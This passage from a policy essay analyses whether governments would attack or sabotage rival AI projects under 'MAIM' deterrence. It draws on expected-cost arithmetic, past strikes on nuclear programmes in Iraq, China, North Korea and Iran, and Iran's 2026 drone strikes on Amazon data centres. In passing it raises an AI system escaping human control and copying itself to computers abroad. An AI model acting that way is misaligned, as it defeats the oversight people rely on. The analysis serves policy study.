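| Open attack | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Open attack | 30% | 23% | 41% |
| Open attack | 50% | 35% | 66% |
| Open attack | 90% | 60% | Never worthwhile |

A government that puts the chance of an AI disaster at 2% would not attack openly even if nuclear war were impossible. At 10%, it would accept up to a 10% chance of nuclear war if the war would be half as bad as the disaster, but only 5% if they would be equally bad. At 50%, those limits rise to 74% and 37%. People who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone are therefore consistent when they call for airstrikes on illegal data centres, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky did in *Time* in 2023. Their conclusion depends on an estimate that most governments do not appear to share.

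Lesser accidents would seldom justify an open attack on a nuclear power. Suppose a foreign AI agent was certain to cause a wave of hacking that cost the rival 50, and an attack would prevent 40 of that loss. If the attack had a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war costing 500, and other costs of 30, its expected cost would be 80. It would be worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war were below 2%. The incidents reported in 2026 were much smaller than the one in this example.

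For a military threat to work, the risk-taker also has to believe that its rival is afraid. That is difficult if the rival runs similar projects, since a government that really expected a one-in-five chance of catastrophe would presumably stop its own companies too. The rival could more believably claim to fear domination, which would come only from the other country's project. Military threats might therefore do more to discourage an open bid for global power than to make anyone test models carefully.

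#### Would anyone really use nuclear weapons over a data centre?

A government that used nuclear weapons in response to the loss of a data centre would invite nuclear retaliation against its own cities. The attacker might therefore doubt that the government would respond this way, and a limited strike could then carry a much smaller chance of nuclear war than the lower rows of the table assume. This is the best argument that MAIM could work against a nuclear power. Delaney's estimate of a 60% chance that the United States would back down reflects similar reasoning.

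However, a conflict could escalate to nuclear war without anyone choosing that at the start. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know was not nuclear. American officials would have a few minutes to decide whether an incoming missile was nuclear. They might also have publicly promised severe retaliation, which can make it hard to back down. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the US government plan for the possibility that a nuclear-armed adversary will threaten strikes, even nuclear ones, if an American project nears a decisive advantage.

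Nuclear weapons may also give the rival less reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that superintelligence could let one state disarm another, but Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures. Delaney adds that a state can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and that an attempt to disable every weapon would probably leave dozens ready to launch. If Fearon and Delaney are right, a nuclear-armed state could live beside a rival with superintelligence without surrendering to it.

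That would remove much of the fear MAIM depends on, but not the fear of an accident. Nuclear weapons can deter a foreign invasion, but they don't protect against an AI system that has escaped everyone's control. An accident is therefore the danger that best justifies attacking a nuclear power, and also the one whose probability governments are least able to agree on.

Covert sabotage avoids part of this problem. It could become worthwhile once the chance of disaster reaches about 2%, because the victim might not know whom to blame and would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over a failed training run. But in the example, sabotage removed only 30% of the danger, and a rich developer could repair the damage and continue. The attacks that nuclear weapons deter least are therefore also the easiest for a risk-taking state to withstand.

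### What weaker states can do

Most countries can neither attack a frontier AI project nor retaliate if they are attacked. Even Britain and France would find their nuclear weapons of little use for restraining another nuclear power, because such weapons help a government refuse demands but are poor at forcing a nuclear-armed state to meet them.

These countries can accept the project, apply economic pressure or try to reach an agreement before the developer deploys the system. Many of them will most likely accept it, and that does not have to lead to disaster. Britain gave up world leadership to the United States in the twentieth century without a fight, although it trusted the United States more than most governments would trust a foreign superintelligence.

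Economic sanctions work best when imposed by the United States and its allies, which control the main reserve currency and many of the largest internet companies. Sanctions are less effective against a rich country and more likely to delay a project than to end it. A broad coalition could still restrict trade with a developer's home country, though each member would lose some of that trade.

An agreement before deployment would have to cover how the system behaves and what its owner does with it. The developer would first show that the system did what people intended, and the governments would then agree on its uses. Medical research and clean energy would be fairly easy to accept, but basic physics research might also produce new weapons. Even a system meant to prevent global catastrophes could cause disputes if it required surveillance of other countries.

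The developer's government would also have to prove it was keeping the agreement. Inspectors could check what large groups of chips were computing. Two countries could build a technical lock that required both to approve certain training runs, much as electronic locks keep unauthorised people from arming nuclear weapons. A small country has little power to demand such a lock, but it could provide neutral inspectors or host the talks.

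Small countries could also shelter whistleblowers. The outside world learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme largely from people who had worked in it. A researcher from an AI laboratory could reveal skipped tests or a secret training run that satellites would never detect. Sheltering whistleblowers would help with Arnold's observation problem and cost a host country much less than spying on dozens of laboratories. However, the developer's government might retaliate by restricting the host's access to the developer's models.

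A country can reduce its own losses without anyone else's permission. Mazarr's proposals for the United States include protecting critical infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and preparing services to run when some systems have failed. A hospital in Australia or Kenya could take the same precautions. If good backups would cut a country's losses from an AI-driven cyberattack from 50 units to 20, they would do so whoever caused the attack. Backups would not protect the country from a superintelligence that nobody could switch off, so it would still depend on decisions made in Washington and Beijing to avoid that danger.

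## What past attacks on nuclear programmes and data centres show

No government appears to have attacked a data centre to stop dangerous AI research, so nobody knows how a developer or its government would respond. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, because governments launched many of them to keep a rival from getting a weapon. Iran did strike Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, but this was during its war with the United States and Israel.

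### When governments attack, and whether it works

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They compared pairs of countries and found that three things made this more likely: past violent conflict between the two, a highly autocratic government in the country with the nuclear programme, and clashing foreign policies.

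The results are evidence against the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that governments would accept serious consequences if they thought a particular country would be a serious threat with nuclear weapons. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past conflict, according to a record of the reproduction. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test Fuhrmann and Kreps's judgements about which plans were serious.

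These findings support one part of the case for MAIM, because they suggest that a frightened government may carry out a threat to attack. But the study looked at attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, so the attackers risked only non-nuclear retaliation. The study is therefore poor evidence of what Washington would risk to stop an AI project in China, or Beijing to stop one in the United States.

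Such attacks are also rare. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons have been targeted more than a dozen times since 1941.

Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* examines whether raids on nuclear programmes in Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria between 1942 and 2007 delayed the development of nuclear weapons. It counts only attacks meant to cause a delay. Peacetime raids worked better than wartime ones. Governments at war often bombed facilities they knew little about, including some that posed little danger, but they chose targets more carefully in peacetime. With so few raids, it is hard to separate the effect of peacetime from the effect of choosing better targets.

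The wartime attacks on Germany's supply of heavy water, a material used in nuclear reactors, show how hard it is to stop production by force. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos sabotaged the plant that made it, but the plant was running again within months, and American bombers attacked it that November. Germany was far from building a bomb even without these attacks.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that an attack's success depends partly on whether foreign suppliers agree not to rebuild what it destroyed. This matters for AI because so few companies make advanced chips. After an attack on a data centre in a small country, the US government could block the owner from importing replacement chips. It would be unlikely to do that to an American developer, and China makes some of its own chips.

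### Iraq: a destroyed reactor and a larger weapons effort

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Many people later credited the raid with preventing Iraq from having a nuclear bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during that war, thanked the pilots for making "our job easier".

Braut-Hegghammer takes a different view in *Revisiting Osirak*, based on new Iraqi sources. The raid set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but it also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower route. Iraq turned to enriching uranium because it had lost the reactor, which could have been a step towards plutonium. The new programme was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The Gulf War interrupted the programme, and UN inspectors then found and dismantled much that the bombers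 had missed.

A raid can therefore delay a weapon and also make it more likely. Suppose a government has a 20% chance of seeking a bomb and would need 7 years to build one. A raid raises the chance to 90% but lengthens the work to 12 years. After 10 years the raid appears to have worked, because the chance that the country has a bomb is zero instead of 20%. But after 15 years that chance is 90%, when it would still have been 20% without the raid. The delay is valuable only if something else stops the programme in the meantime, as the Gulf War did in Iraq.

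The United States and China already want to lead in AI, so an attack could hardly give them that ambition. Iraq's experience is more of a warning about a country with a modest civilian AI industry, whose government might respond to an attack by starting a secret military project.

### China: a strike the United States decided against

In July 1963 President John F. Kennedy, who feared a Chinese nuclear bomb, told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also considered air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

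In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China carry out its first nuclear test than launch an unprovoked attack on its nuclear facilities. Bombing might have missed some facilities, and China could have rebuilt the rest and retaliated against American allies in Asia. A State Department study had also concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance much. China tested its bomb on October 16.

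American intelligence was wrong about both the date and the design of China's first bomb. In August, analysts had judged a test unlikely before the end of the year, and they had expected a plutonium bomb. China used enriched uranium, so an attack on its plutonium reactor would have missed the source of the first bomb. A spy agency could just as easily watch a country's largest data centre while a smaller one trained the dangerous model.

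The American discussions were mostly secret, so they do not show whether an explicit threat of attack would have stopped China. Earlier American threats had, if anything, the opposite effect. In the 1950s, during the Korean War and a crisis over Taiwan, Washington hinted at using nuclear weapons against China, and these hints helped persuade Mao Zedong that China needed its own.

Waiting turned out better than Kennedy feared. China did not use the bomb, and President Richard Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the first test. This gives some support to the view that a country could live beside a rival with very advanced AI. It is less reassuring about accidents, because an AI system, unlike a nuclear bomb in storage, could copy itself to computers in other countries.

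### North Korea: threats with and without a deal

In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared a plan to bomb North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon, where the country could extract plutonium for weapons. The attack itself looked feasible, but North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul, and American officials expected a full war to kill or injure hundreds of thousands of people. This threat meant North Korea could deter an attack fairly well before it had a confirmed nuclear weapon.

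Former US president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994, and the United States and North Korea reached a deal that October. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

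The threat may have helped bring about the freeze, but North Korea was also offered things it wanted, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. By August 2017, North Korea had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. That month President Trump threatened it with "fire and fury" and made no such offer, and it tested its most powerful bomb less than a month later.

A military threat against an AI project might likewise work better if it came with an offer, such as access to chips or a share in the benefits. The enrichment dispute also shows the limits of such an offer, because inspectors could confirm that the reactor at Yongbyon was off, but they could learn little from this about work elsewhere.

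### Iran: threats, sabotage and two rounds of attacks

Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet made uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially confirmed this. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and by 2013 it had around 19,000. The sabotage slowed the programme for a while but did not persuade Iran to give it up.

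The 2015 nuclear deal slowed Iran's nuclear programme more than attacks had. By the usual estimate, Iran would have needed about a year under the deal to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before it. Inspectors could also monitor Iran's nuclear sites. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later expanded its enrichment.

In March 2025 President Trump publicly threatened Iran with bombing if it did not agree to a new deal. Iran kept enriching uranium, and its stock enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons, grew from about 275 kilograms in February to 441 by mid-June. Israel attacked on June 13, and American bombers later joined in.

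The threat may still have had some effect, because Iran had not built a bomb. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* cites reports that American intelligence did not think Iran was actively making one. Iran may have come as close to building a bomb as it dared without taking the final step. A government facing a red line at fully automated AI research could likewise stop just short of it.

The United States and Israel disagreed about how close Iran was to a nuclear weapon. According to CSIS, American analysts thought Iran needed one or two weeks to produce the uranium and at least three months to make a weapon it could deliver. Israel's Mossad thought it could build a crude device in 15 days. Part of the gap arose because the two estimates were for different kinds of weapon. If two close allies could differ this much after decades of inspections, rivals would struggle even more to agree on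 when an AI model had become dangerous.

#### How much the bombing delayed

Before the June 2025 attack, US intelligence thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards it estimated nine months to a year, according to Middle East Eye (2026). The bombing therefore added three to nine months, which is comparable to the seven months of growth that an AI industry would lose if an attack destroyed half its chips.

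The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May that the estimate had not changed two months into that war. The new attacks had mostly hit conventional military targets, although Israel also bombed some important nuclear sites.

These estimates are of how quickly Iran could build a bomb if it tried, but so far it seems not to have tried. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had identified no repair work at the damaged sites since June 2025, according to WGAU's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). That 16-month pause is longer than the delay American analysts had estimated.

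Fear of another attack is a plausible reason for Iran's pause, which makes the pause some of the best evidence that repeated force can restrain a programme. But it came only after two wars, and Iran could not strike back at American cities as China could.

#### What the attacks made harder to see

The IAEA can also monitor much less of Iran's nuclear programme than it could before the bombing. Iran has not let inspectors return to the sites, and the agency cannot verify what happened to the 441 kilograms of enriched uranium, which it should normally check every month. If enriched further, the uranium could be enough for as many as 10 bombs, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

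The attack that damaged Iran's known enrichment plants also stopped inspectors from examining a new one. Iran told the IAEA about the new plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks about inspections could not go ahead while Trump was threatening further attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's stated reason is awkward for MAIM's supporters, who expect the threat of attack to help states obtain inspections.

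US officials also believe Iran moved centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried complex near Natanz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. Bombs would have trouble reaching them there.

#### Iran's intentions

The February attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. US intelligence agencies think Mojtaba is more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father was. The Jerusalem Post reports that Iranian officials who argue that only a bomb can deter American and Israeli attacks may also have gained influence.

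ANI's *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms* points out that much of the evidence about Mojtaba Khamenei's views comes from before the war. That evidence therefore does not show that the bombing changed his mind. The attack may have mattered mainly because it brought to power a man who already held those views. Iran's foreign ministry maintains that the country has declared all its nuclear activities.

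American analysts also expected that further strikes would do little to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). A government that wants an AI developer to accept limits would face the same problem if bombing reduced the developer's abilities but made the developer's government less willing to negotiate.

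| Case | Threat or attack | What happened to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel destroyed a reactor | A secret weapons programme began and took a slower route |
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack and decided against it | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States prepared an attack, then made a deal | Plutonium work stopped for about eight years; first test in 2006 |
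| Iran, 2025–26 | The United States and Israel threatened and then attacked | No known repairs by October 2026, but inspectors had lost track of the uranium |

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On March 1, 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones struck facilities of Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services. The March attacks damaged two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site again in July, and Iranian state media said they had "destroyed" it.

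AWS groups its data centres into zones so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. This protects them better against a fire or a power cut than against an enemy who can hit several sites. More than six months after Iranian strikes on its facilities, AWS could not restore its Bahrain network or one of its three zones in the UAE, according to Cabral (2026), in *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out*. Some customers lost their data permanently, as Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*.

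AWS told customers to move their data to other regions and gave no date for completing repairs, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A frontier developer could probably protect its models better than some of these customers protected their files. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but the chips would be far harder to replace.

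#### Reasons and legality

Iran retaliated for the American and Israeli attacks by firing at Gulf states that host US forces. Iranian media justified the strikes on Amazon's data centres by linking them to enemy military and intelligence work. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington helped make the centres targets by using such facilities for military as well as civilian business.

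The laws of war protect civilian buildings unless their use contributes effectively to military action and destroying them would bring a definite military advantage. Even then, an attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with that advantage. A cloud data centre might serve a hospital, a bank and an army from the same building. To justify the strikes, Iran would therefore need to show that these particular sites did military work, not just that the US military uses Amazon's cloud. It would also need to show that the harm to everyone else who relied on the sites was not excessive compared with the military advantage.

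Lawyers also disagree about whether the law protects data itself as a civilian object, or only the building and machines, which matters to customers who have lost their files.

An attacker would find it harder to justify bombing a data centre used only to train a model, because research that may one day produce a weapon does not contribute to fighting now. But if the developer also ran models there for an army at war, the data centre could become a lawful target.

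#### The effect on data centres in the Gulf

The UAE had planned to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus, one of the largest outside the United States, on a single site in Abu Dhabi. Reuters' sources said that after the attacks, officials began to favour a network of smaller sites around the country. They were also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings. In April, Iran's armed forces had published a video naming the campus's first section, Stargate UAE, as a potential target.

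Work on that section, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, was continuing in September. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said the whole campus was progressing as planned. But Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI, which had been expected to take a fifth of the full capacity, had not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. Tom's Hardware did not establish that the war caused the delay.

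A developer looking for a country with lax rules also has to consider the risk of war. If a $30 billion cluster had a 5% chance of being destroyed each year, the expected loss would be $1.5 billion a year, six times the $250 million that safety rules cost for a training run in the earlier example. Moving to the Gulf to avoid those rules would then be a bad trade, even if electricity there were cheap and plentiful.

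The Emirati plans also point to a problem for MAIM, which relies on data centres remaining vulnerable to attack. The natural response to being bombed is to spread data centres out, build them underground and buy interceptors. Each step makes the next attack harder, and some also make it harder for outsiders to see what a data centre is being used for.

Iran's strikes show that a country with drones and missiles can put expensive computing out of action for months. They are not evidence that threats make developers more careful, because Iran did not demand any change in how anyone trained or tested AI, and Amazon could not have prevented the strikes on its buildings by running better safety tests.

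### Threats that worked without anyone noticing

The record of attacks leaves out governments that were deterred from starting a programme by the threat of one. Suppose 100 governments consider a nuclear programme while facing a threat of attack. Sixty drop the idea before outsiders notice, 10 start and then stop, and 30 carry on. A historian who knows only about the 40 programmes that began would count 10 successes and conclude that threats work 25% of the time, even though 70 of the 100 gave up.

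Counting all 70 as successes would also be a mistake. If 45 of the first 60 would have dropped the idea anyway because of its cost, the threat stopped 25 of the 55 governments that would otherwise have gone ahead, or about 45%. Historians rarely have the evidence to calculate this percentage, because it depends on what each government would have done without the threat.

Libya and Iran may be examples of such successes. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq. It also wanted relief from sanctions and had been talking to Britain and the United States before the invasion, so fear was probably only part of the reason. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran may have stopped it because it feared being invaded next, but some of its secret nuclear sites had also just been exposed.

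AI projects could leave even fewer traces. A government that received a private warning could tell a company to postpone a training run, and the company could blame a shortage of chips. Neither would have much reason to reveal the warning, and the government that made the threat might never learn whether it had worked.
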